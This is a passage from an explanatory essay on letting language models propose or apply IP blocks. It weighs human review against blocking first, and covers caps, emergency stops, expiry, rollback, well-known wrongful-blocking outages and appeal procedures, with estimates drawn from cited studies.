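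For blocking, the more worrying figure is the 48%. Even without a verdict to follow, professionals judged almost half of these harmless emails malicious. The payment scheme may have contributed, because analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. If *p* is the probability that an email is malicious, calling it malicious earns more on average when

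4*p* > 1 − *p*

which means whenever *p* exceeds 20%. A security team that answers for every intrusion but never hears from the people it blocks has a similar incentive to approve.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested, without a language model, how people judge alarms when more of them are false. It analysed the decisions of 51 participants, recruited mostly from computing courses and mailing lists at a university in North Carolina. Each participant judged 50 alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

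Median precision was 80% in the first group and 33% in the second. The second group also took about 40% longer, but the share of real attacks participants caught didn't differ significantly between the groups.

Precision fell because the second group reviewed 43 false alarms instead of 25, and only seven real ones. The fall doesn't mean that false alarms made people judge worse, since both groups got about three-quarters of their decisions right, and the averages imply that both wrongly escalated roughly a quarter of the false alarms. Review still helped the second group, whose precision was more than twice the 14% it would have had by escalating everything.

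Applying these error rates to the 10,940 proposed blocks gives a rough estimate of what requiring human approval for every block could achieve. The last column includes the 50 attackers that the model misses.

| Reviewers | Correct blocks | Wrongful blocks | Precision | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 50 |
| With the error rates in Bono | 836 | about 5,400 | 13% | 164 |
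| With the error rates in Layman and Roden's second group | about 660 | about 2,300 | 22% | about 340 |

Emails and login alarms are different from IP addresses, so these figures are only illustrations. But they suggest that human reviewers would remove between half and three-quarters of the wrongful blocks, leave thousands in place, and let in three to seven times as many attackers.

Human approval is even less attractive when the model is already accurate. If the model proposes the same 950 correct blocks but only 106 wrongful ones (90% precision), reviewers with the error rates in Bono would reject 49 of the wrongful blocks and 114 of the correct ones. Review may still be worthwhile if each wrongful block shuts out hundreds of people, but not if it shuts out only one.

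Expertise probably helps reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, though perhaps not enough. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on judging tutoring sessions, tutors who saw only the AI's label were wrong 66% of the time when the label was wrong, compared with 76% for people recruited online. Participants without AI suggestions made fewer errors on the same questions.

### Fatigue and bulk approval

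Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, most of them unimportant. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible share are confirmed compromises. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of aviation, medical and military research that found people are especially likely to skip their own checks when their mental workload is high.

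Layman and Roden's experiment is weak evidence about fatigue because each session lasted about an hour. Participants decided faster as they went on, which could mean they had learned the task or were getting tired. Both groups reported similar workloads.

Understaffing can unintentionally turn review into a formality. If ten people share the 10,940 proposals over an eight-hour day, each has about 26 seconds per proposal. Layman and Roden's participants took 16 to 21 seconds on average to read a short table and still got a quarter of their decisions wrong. A reviewer who has to open logs and look up the address's owner can't do much in 26 seconds.

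Baker's agent has an `/approve-all` command that lets reviewers approve actions in bulk. The studies by Bono and by Layman and Roden required a separate decision on each case, so their results may overstate how well reviewers perform with such a command. Layman and Roden cite earlier experiments in which operators who lacked the information to check an alarm tended either to obey all alarms or to ignore them all. Bulk approval makes it easy to obey every alarm, and a queue in which unanswered requests expire makes it easy to ignore them.

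A bulk command is reasonable if the cases share the same evidence, such as 40 addresses that sent the same exploit code within a minute. The software should then show what the cases have in common and remove any address with signs of legitimate use from the batch, so that a person has to decide on it separately.

### What to put in front of a reviewer

Explanations can help people notice a wrong verdict, but they can also make it more convincing. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four styles of explanation. Accuracy was 65% with a confidence bar alone, 71% with a written rationale, 78% when participants could see what would change the recommendation (for example, if the address were not on a threat list), and 82% with a confidence bar and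 an optional rationale.

In one small study, novices trusted fluent explanations too readily. The study had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether people do better with any of these displays than they do alone. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products.

Explanations don't always make reviewers more accurate. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people were shown an AI's predictions about income and reoffending. Adding analysis written by a language model didn't significantly change their accuracy or their over-reliance on the predictions. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites an explanation tool that analysts seldom used and that didn't make them more accurate.

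*Trusting the Tool* offers a possible reason for the mixed results. It cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A paragraph saying that an address "shows persistent malicious behaviour" is hard to check, but a link to the 41 failed logins isn't. A useful screen for a proposed block might therefore look like this:

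```
Proposal:   block 203.0.113.45, all ports, 1 hour
Evidence:   41 failed logins on 38 accounts, 02:10-02:14 [open log]
Shared by:  at least 12 customers in the past 7 days
Against:    2 of them placed orders yesterday from this address
If we wait: no login has succeeded; all accounts need a second factor
```

The reviewer can use the raw log to spot anything the model misread, provided the screen marks any text that outsiders could have written. The number of customers is a minimum estimate of how many people the block might shut out, because it counts only those who logged in.

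Showing reviewers the evidence against blocking matters because most of what is on the screen supports blocking. Rajhans recommends showing this counter-evidence. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) goes further by showing evidence for and against each possible type of traffic without recommending an answer. In a test of the tool, 13 people who weren't security analysts became 21% more accurate and 24% faster. However, the tool uses conventional machine learning, and a small test with novices is weak evidence about professionals.

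The reviewer can judge from the last line how urgent the decision is. Here the attacker has gained nothing and probably can't, so spending ten minutes on the 12 customers adds little risk. If one login had succeeded on an account without a second factor, the reviewer would need to act at once, perhaps by locking the account.

Reviewers' decisions also depend on when they see the model's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's advice if they must decide before seeing it. Singh and colleagues warn that delaying advice can also make experienced analysts ignore it when it is right. Hiding the verdict therefore suits the random sample best, because reviewers are meant to judge those cases independently and nobody is waiting for the answer. The sample should include some addresses that the model did not propose to block, or reviewers will know that every case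 is a proposed block.

Some analysts seem to want help with evidence more than they want verdicts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a study of 45 analysts at one organisation who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The most common purpose was understanding a command (31%), followed by writing and editing text (22%).

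A team can measure its own reviewers with Bono's method. The team adds addresses it knows are harmless to the review queue, gives a plausible reason for blocking each one, and counts how many of these blocks the reviewers approve. The software must keep the approved test blocks from reaching the firewall.

### Does a person in the loop make blocking safe?

The best argument for human review is that people know things the model doesn't. Help Net Security's *Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations* quotes Kim Hammar, who considers fully autonomous incident response unrealistic in the next few years because networks, attacks and regulations differ so much. Layman and Roden cite an experiment in which knowledge of the particular network improved decisions more than general security expertise did. For example, an employee may recognise a strange nightly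 connection as the payroll supplier's, which no reputation database records. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) explores ways to improve models' security reasoning. Better models may need less human help, but they still can't use local knowledge they haven't been given.

The argument for blocking first is that waiting also does harm. Let *q* be the precision of the proposed blocks and *T* the time until a person decides. An unblocked attacker does harm *a* per hour, and a wrongful block does harm *c* per hour to everyone it shuts out. For each proposal, waiting for approval costs *qaT* on average, while blocking first and reviewing later costs (1 − *q*)*cT*. The delay *T* cancels, so blocking first does less harm if

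*a* / *c* > (1 − *q*) / *q*

At the example's precision of 8.7%, blocking before review is better than blocking after it only if an attacker does more than 10.5 times as much harm per hour as a wrongful block. At 90% precision, the threshold falls to one-ninth as much harm. Faster review reduces the harm in both cases but doesn't change which is better.

This assumes that harm builds up evenly, that attackers stay at the same address, and that the reviewer is equally accurate before and after the block. Each assumption can fail. An intruder who needs 27 seconds to reach a second machine will have done so long before anybody approves a block, which favours blocking first. Some wrongful blocks do irreversible harm, such as making an applicant miss a deadline. Blocking also hides some of the evidence that a later reviewer would need.

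"Human in the loop" is too vague to be a safety claim because it doesn't specify whether a person approves a block beforehand or reviews it afterward. A person should probably approve blocks first on a hospital's public appointment page, where one address may serve many patients and an attack on the page alone may do little damage. The system should probably block first on the hospital's remote login, where an intruder could spread ransomware. In both cases, someone has to decide what happens when nobody responds. If a proposed block lapses, the attacker stays connected. If a block stays in place until a person reviews it, an understaffed team can leave innocent people shut out for weeks.

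## Limiting and undoing wrongful blocks

However good the tests and the reviewers are, some wrongful blocks will reach the firewall. The harm they do depends on how many there are, how many people each one shuts out and how long it lasts. Multiplying these gives a rough daily total:

wrongly blocked user-hours = *B* × (1 − *P*) × *N* × *T*

The access lost to each day's wrongful blocks, in user-hours, is the number of wrongful blocks multiplied by the mean number of people using each address and the hours a block lasts. A system that makes 1,000 blocks a day with 90% precision makes 100 wrongful ones. If each shuts out ten people for 24 hours, the total is 24,000 user-hours. A cap of five blocks an hour, or 120 a day, lowers the total to 2,880 at the same precision. If blocks also expire after two hours, it falls to 240.

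Caps and emergency stops lower *B*. Human review and pre-block tests raise *P*, limits on the size of a range lower *N*, and expiry, rollback and appeals shorten *T*. Milder responses change none of the four terms but make each hour of a wrongful block less harmful.

Shortening blocks can prevent more harm than making the model more cautious. If the two wrongful actions a day in Canale's simulation had each blocked an address with ten users for 24 hours, those users would have lost a total of 480 user-hours of access a day. The stricter confidence threshold would have reduced that to 312, and having blocks expire after two hours would have reduced it to 40.

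The formula leaves out innocent people who share an address with a real attacker. If the 900 correct blocks in the example also affect ten people each, nine of them innocent, they add 194,400 user-hours, about eight times the damage from the wrongful blocks. Better precision doesn't help these people, but caps and expiry help them as much as anyone else.

### Caps on blocks and ranges

A daily cap limits the harm from wrongful blocks even when the model fails completely. If every block were wrongful and each address had ten users, a cap of 120 two-hour blocks a day would limit lost access to 2,400 user-hours a day.

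Errors can come in bursts. Canale tested a malware classifier, not a language model, on a simulated company that installed 3,000 new harmless programs a day. The classifier raised about five false alarms a day when the programs came from familiar development tools and 539 when they came from unfamiliar ones. A later stage that gave less weight to frequent alarms held the total at 47 a day, but the share of attacks found fell from 98% to 49%.

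A cap has the same drawback, because it limits blocking during a real attack as much as during a burst of errors. At five blocks an hour, blocking the 51,000 addresses of the botnet that CrowdSec described would take 425 days. If blocks expire after two hours, the botnet would never be fully blocked, because no more than ten blocks would be in force at once. A website with a cap therefore needs a second defence that doesn't work address by address, such as limiting the total number of searches it will run, counting failed logins by account or blocking a client fingerprint.

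Attackers can also use up a cap on blocks with decoys. A separate cap for each service would at least keep decoys on the public website from using up the blocks meant for the remote login.

A cap on the number of blocks doesn't limit how many addresses each block covers. A block on 256 addresses counts as one, but with ten users per address it shuts out 2,560 people. The worst case, a block on every address on the internet, has already occurred without a language model. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012), also known as RFC 6471, gives guidelines for public lists of addresses that send spam. It reports that the manager of one such list entered 0/0, which covers every address. Any mail server that trusted the list could have rejected all its incoming mail.

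Code can prevent a model from blocking a whole range of IPv4 addresses by refusing any automatic block larger than a single address. IPv6 needs a different limit because one household usually has a whole range of addresses, and an attacker can switch to another address within that range.

A larger block is sometimes justified, as with the few ranges in which CrowdSec found more than 100 offenders each. Ordinary code can calculate which ranges to block. *Optimal Filtering of Malicious IP Sources* (2008) tested this calculation on victims attacked from up to 100,000 addresses in a day. When the rules had to cover every attacker, the best choice of ranges blocked up to 85% fewer harmless addresses than a general-purpose clustering method did. The paper also considers leaving some attackers unblocked when blocking their ranges would also block too many harmless addresses. The operator has to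 decide how many harmless addresses to block, at most, to stop one attacker.

### Stops

An emergency stop suspends automatic blocking when something looks abnormal. If a system proposes an average of 20 blocks an hour and the proposals are independent, the hourly count would exceed 40 by chance only about once in four or five years. A higher count almost certainly means that something has changed, but the cause could be a fault or an attack. Stopping is the right response to a fault, but during an attack it lets the attacker switch off the defence by triggering enough blocks.

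The share of proposed blocks that hit known customers is a better trigger for the stop. If one proposed block in 50 normally covers an address from which a customer recently logged in, and the share suddenly rises to one in three, the system is probably misfiring. The stop has to count proposed blocks rather than completed ones, because with a cap of five an hour, the number of completed blocks never looks unusual, however many the model proposes.

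Test cases can reveal a fault before it affects anyone. Lewis and Sergeant describe a convention among email blocklists that the entry 127.0.0.2 should always be present and 127.0.0.1 never should. If 127.0.0.1 appears, the list probably includes the whole internet, and mail servers should stop using it. A blocking agent could likewise give its model one obvious attack and one obviously harmless case every hour. The attack would have exposed the fault in Baker's agent, whose empty answers looked the same as finding nothing to block.

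After stopping a blocker, its operator still has to deal with the blocks it already made. Lewis and Sergeant cite a popular list whose maintainers disable a faulty source, delete every entry it produced and publish an explanation. To do the same, the operator of a language-model blocker needs to know which model version, prompt and data led to each block. Without this information, the operator must either delete every block or check them one at a time.

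### Milder responses

A system can respond to suspicious traffic with measures short of a full block. Google Cloud's automatically deployed rules can challenge visitors or limit their request rate. Language models can propose such measures too. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes ShieldGPT, which wrote commands for routers and other defences that included rate limits as well as IP blocks.

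If 95% of wrongly suspected people pass a challenge and the others give up, the 24,000 user-hours in the example fall to 1,200, plus a short delay for everyone who passes. But a challenge only works for a person with a browser. Duke (2025) reports in *Public postmortem* that 80% of page views at Buttondown, an email newsletter service, come from scrapers and from RSS readers, which fetch new articles for subscribers. RSS readers can't solve a puzzle, so a challenge on Buttondown's feeds would effectively block these programs.

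Rate limits work badly when they count requests by address. The example in Google Cloud's instructions allows 500 requests per address in two minutes, which is generous for one person. But 200 people active behind a shared address would get only 2.5 requests each, and a single web page can need more. The botnet, with barely more than one request per address, would never reach the limit. In the same example, the server answers excess requests with error 404, which normally means that a page doesn't exist, so a wrongly limited visitor would have no reason to suspect a block.

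### Expiry

Expiry is the only one of these controls that ends a wrongful block even if nobody notices the mistake. Lewis and Sergeant recommend very short listings for automated systems that detect abuse quickly, because the system will soon list an address again if the abuse resumes. In their experience, the error rate of some automated lists rises with the time since the last detection.

The price is that attackers can return. If an attacker resumes as soon as a block ends and the system needs *D* hours to block the address again, the attacker has access for a share of the time equal to

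*D* / (*D* + *T*)

If detection takes half an hour, an attacker who resumes as soon as each block expires is unblocked about 20% of the time with two-hour blocks and 2% with 24-hour blocks. Longer blocks for repeat offenders reduce this share, provided that each extension is based on new activity rather than the number of past blocks.

Fastly, which delivers and protects websites, says its service adds an address to a shared feed once attacks from it pass a threshold, and removes it after 24 hours unless it has attacked again. The company gives the example of an attacker on a coffee shop's network. Other customers on that network should be able to shop online once the attacker has left. Each website's owner chooses whether to block, limit or only monitor the listed addresses. The service protects more than 90,000 applications, so one wrongful entry could shut the same person out of many sites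 for a day. Fastly's description gives no false positive rate and does not mention language models.

Expiry helps less than the formula implies if the model repeats its mistakes. Suppose there is no cap and the system blocks every address again as soon as its two-hour block ends. It then makes 12,000 blocks a day instead of 1,000, and the damage is still 24,000 user-hours. The system therefore also has to give old evidence less weight over time. In a part of Canale's simulation that used no language model, each address or account kept a risk score that halved after a set time. Lengthening that time from one hour to 24 raised false positives from 9.7 to 120 a day. The share of attacks found within a limit of ten false positives a day fell from 56% to 33%.

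A blocking rule that was right at first can later cause wrongful blocks if it has no expiry date. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes emergency rules that the software platform added during past attacks and never removed. The rules matched combinations of technical traits and behaviour, not IP addresses alone, and GitHub mentions no language model. They later blocked ordinary visitors who had made only a handful of requests. These errors affected three or four in every 100,000 requests, too few to trigger a safeguard that stops blocking when the number of blocks is unusual. GitHub learned of the errors from complaints on social media, and now treats such rules as temporary unless somebody documents a decision to keep them.

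Italy's Piracy Shield blocks addresses on a larger scale. Copyright holders report IP addresses and domain names to the platform, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. People choose the targets, so the results don't measure a model's accuracy, but the providers block them without checking first. In *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues reconstructed the list from a leak. Of 10,918 IPv4 addresses blocked since February 2024, 98.6% were still blocked in June 2025, although only about half still responded to a scan.

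Sommese and colleagues found that the blocks affected 510 working websites unrelated to streaming, 508 of them through 131 IP addresses. The true number is probably higher, because the team could not classify 804 other sites and most of the affected domains did not respond. Domains stayed affected for about 320 days on average, 3,840 times as long as a two-hour block. Similar blocks in France applied for a limited time, which the team thinks is probably why there were few complaints there.

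### Rollback when legitimate traffic falls

Rollback means removing recent blocks that appear to have shut out real users. Tencent Cloud's *Solution for False Alarms and False Positives* describes a manual procedure for a sudden drop in traffic. Customers switch the intrusion defence to observe-only mode, turn off the blocklist, sort the blocked addresses by number of blocks, and add the wrongly blocked ones to an allowlist. Then they turn the protection back on and check whether traffic returns to normal. Every attacker on the blocklist has access while it is off, so it would be safer to undo only the blocks made shortly before the drop.

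Software can watch for a drop in successful logins after a block, but small drops are hard to distinguish from normal variation. A site with 400 successful logins an hour will often see 20 more or fewer by chance, so a block that stops 100 logins an hour is noticeable but one that stops ten is not.

Splitting the login total by internet provider makes smaller errors visible. If a provider's customers normally log in ten times an hour, the chance of an hour with no logins is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. With 40 such providers, chance alone would cause a false alarm roughly every three weeks. A real site would see more false alarms, because people log in less at night and on holidays. This check could reveal a block that cut off a whole mobile network, but it would miss one that affected a single household.

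A fall in traffic after a block doesn't prove that the block caused it. An attack that overloads a server also drives customers away, and removing the blocks then would make things worse. The measure used to decide whether to remove blocks should also be one that attackers can't easily fake, such as completed payments.

Some designs offer rollback without solving the problem of when to start it, which depends on someone or something recognising that a block was a mistake. *AgenticCyber* (2025) describes a system of language-model agents that can block addresses through a firewall when a combined risk score exceeds 0.7, and lists rollback for false positives among the system's features.

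Operators can also introduce changes gradually. Cloudflare describes an internal system called Snapstone that applies a new configuration to its network in stages, monitors the effects and reverses the change if they are bad. Operators of a blocking system could do the same with a new prompt or model by letting it control a small share of the servers first. This would catch a model that makes widespread wrongful blocks, but not one that wrongly blocks only a few people on each server.

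### Outages and how long they lasted

On 19 October 2024, Piracy Shield cut off Google Drive across Italy. AGCOM's *Diffida a DAZN e richiamo a tutti i soggetti obbligati* (2024), a statement by Italy's communications regulator, attributes the block to a mistaken report by the sports broadcaster DAZN. DAZN's report named a domain that Google Drive depends on and, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Drive Blackout in Italy After Another Major Anti-Piracy Blunder*, a Google IP address. According to Stucchi, who presented the case to a meeting of network operators, the order came at 18:56 and the platform removed it at about 00:20, nearly five and a half hours later.

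Removing the order did not immediately restore access. Computers store the answers to earlier lookups of a domain name, so some users still reached the wrong address the next day. The block had also affected RIPE Atlas, the network of measuring devices, according to TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield Crisis Erupts as AGCOM Board Member Slams Huge Toll*. A blocker that cuts off its owner's monitoring system would lose the data it needs to undo the block.

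Filters can also cause outages by malfunctioning, without misclassifying any visitors. Buttondown's firewall checks visitors against a list of bad addresses, which each server loads when it starts. In July 2025, the database behind that list grew from a few hundred records to a few hundred thousand, and new servers stopped responding while they read it. Duke reports several days of repeated downtime before a one-line code change fixed the problem.

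Cloudflare reports a 114-minute disruption on 20 June 2024, during which up to 2.1% of requests received an error page. The company traced it partly to automatic traffic rerouting and partly to a new measure against denial-of-service attacks. Its outage of 18 November 2025 began in the module that scores visitors for signs of automation. According to Cloudflare, a machine-learning model produces these scores from a file that the company updates every few minutes. That file caused the failure. A blocker that loads new data this often can spread a fault across a whole network before anyone notices.

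None of these accounts mentions a language model. Public reports of outages caused by a language model's IP blocks are hard to find, but their scarcity is weak evidence that such blocking is safe. There may be few organisations that let a language model block addresses unattended, and those that do have little reason to publish their mistakes.

### Notice, appeal and removal

People can't report a wrongful block they don't know about. A firewall that drops packets sends no explanation. A web server can instead return a page explaining that the site has blocked the address, when the block will end and how to object. A reference number on that page would let the operator find the responsible rule quickly. GitHub had to compare differently formatted logs from several layers of its infrastructure to find which rule had refused a visitor.

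If people aren't notified of a block, even experts may never discover that it caused their problems. In May 2024, Piracy Shield disrupted a Portuguese hosting company's services for 16 days because the company had rented an address that the platform had blocked in February. The company told Sommese and colleagues that it noticed the disruption only when it lost email contact with Italian customers. It solved the problem by asking for a new address, without discovering that the old one had been blocked.

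Blocked visitors must still be able to reach the explanation and the contact route. Piracy Shield's list once contained the address of a page on which Telecom Italia told customers why they couldn't reach a site. Lewis and Sergeant say operators of email blocklists must not let the list block removal requests, and advise them to offer a second means of contact in case an attack disables the first. A shop could offer a telephone number or a form on another company's servers.

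They also call for an answer within two days, or seven at most. That is reasonable for listings that last for months but too slow for a two-hour block. Where detection is fast, they favour removal with "no questions asked", because the system can list a real attacker again almost at once. Limiting the number of requests makes this policy harder to abuse. If a language model handles appeals, it should treat them as untrusted text, since attackers can write them too.

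How well appeals work depends on how many people share the address. If each blocked person has a chance *q* of complaining, the chance that the operator receives at least one complaint is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If each user of a blocked address independently has a 1% chance of appealing, the chance of at least one appeal is 87% for an address with 200 users but only 1% for an address with one. Appeals can therefore correct some of the most damaging blocks, but a household with its own address will usually have to wait for the block to expire.

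Piracy Shield had no appeal procedure at launch. Since October 2024, owners have been able to ask the regulator to lift a block within five days if they show that no illegal activity is taking place. But the list remains secret, so many owners don't know they need to ask. APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025), a summary by the same research team, calls for each block to be published as soon as it takes effect.

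Suppliers' channels for reporting wrongful blocks often serve the website's owner rather than the blocked visitor. In *Bot Feedback Loop*, Cloudflare describes its own channel, which is available to enterprise customers who pay for bot management. These customers can report people whom Cloudflare wrongly scored as bots, and the company uses the reports to train its next model. A report doesn't restore access by itself, but the owner can add an exception, which Cloudflare advises making as narrow as possible. It recommends an exception for an IP address only if the address belongs entirely to the traffic the owner wants to allow. A visitor behind CGNAT shares an IP address with other users, so the owner would need another way to let that person in.

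Removing an address from one list may not be enough, because other organisations may have copied the list. Lewis and Sergeant note that large users often download a whole list instead of querying it each time. Each copied entry should therefore have an expiry date, and organisations should delete entries from their copies once they are removed from the original. If the blocking system also reported the address to a reputation database, the operator has to withdraw that report too, or the agent may later treat its own mistake as independent evidence. Backups need the same correction, since some list operators have brought back removed entries by restoring old data.

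Old entries can also harm people unconnected with the original abuse. Sommese and colleagues found 453 addresses that somebody leased after Piracy Shield had blocked them, and the platform had unblocked only two of them. A company would do well to check an address against public blocklists before leasing it, but it can't check unpublished lists.
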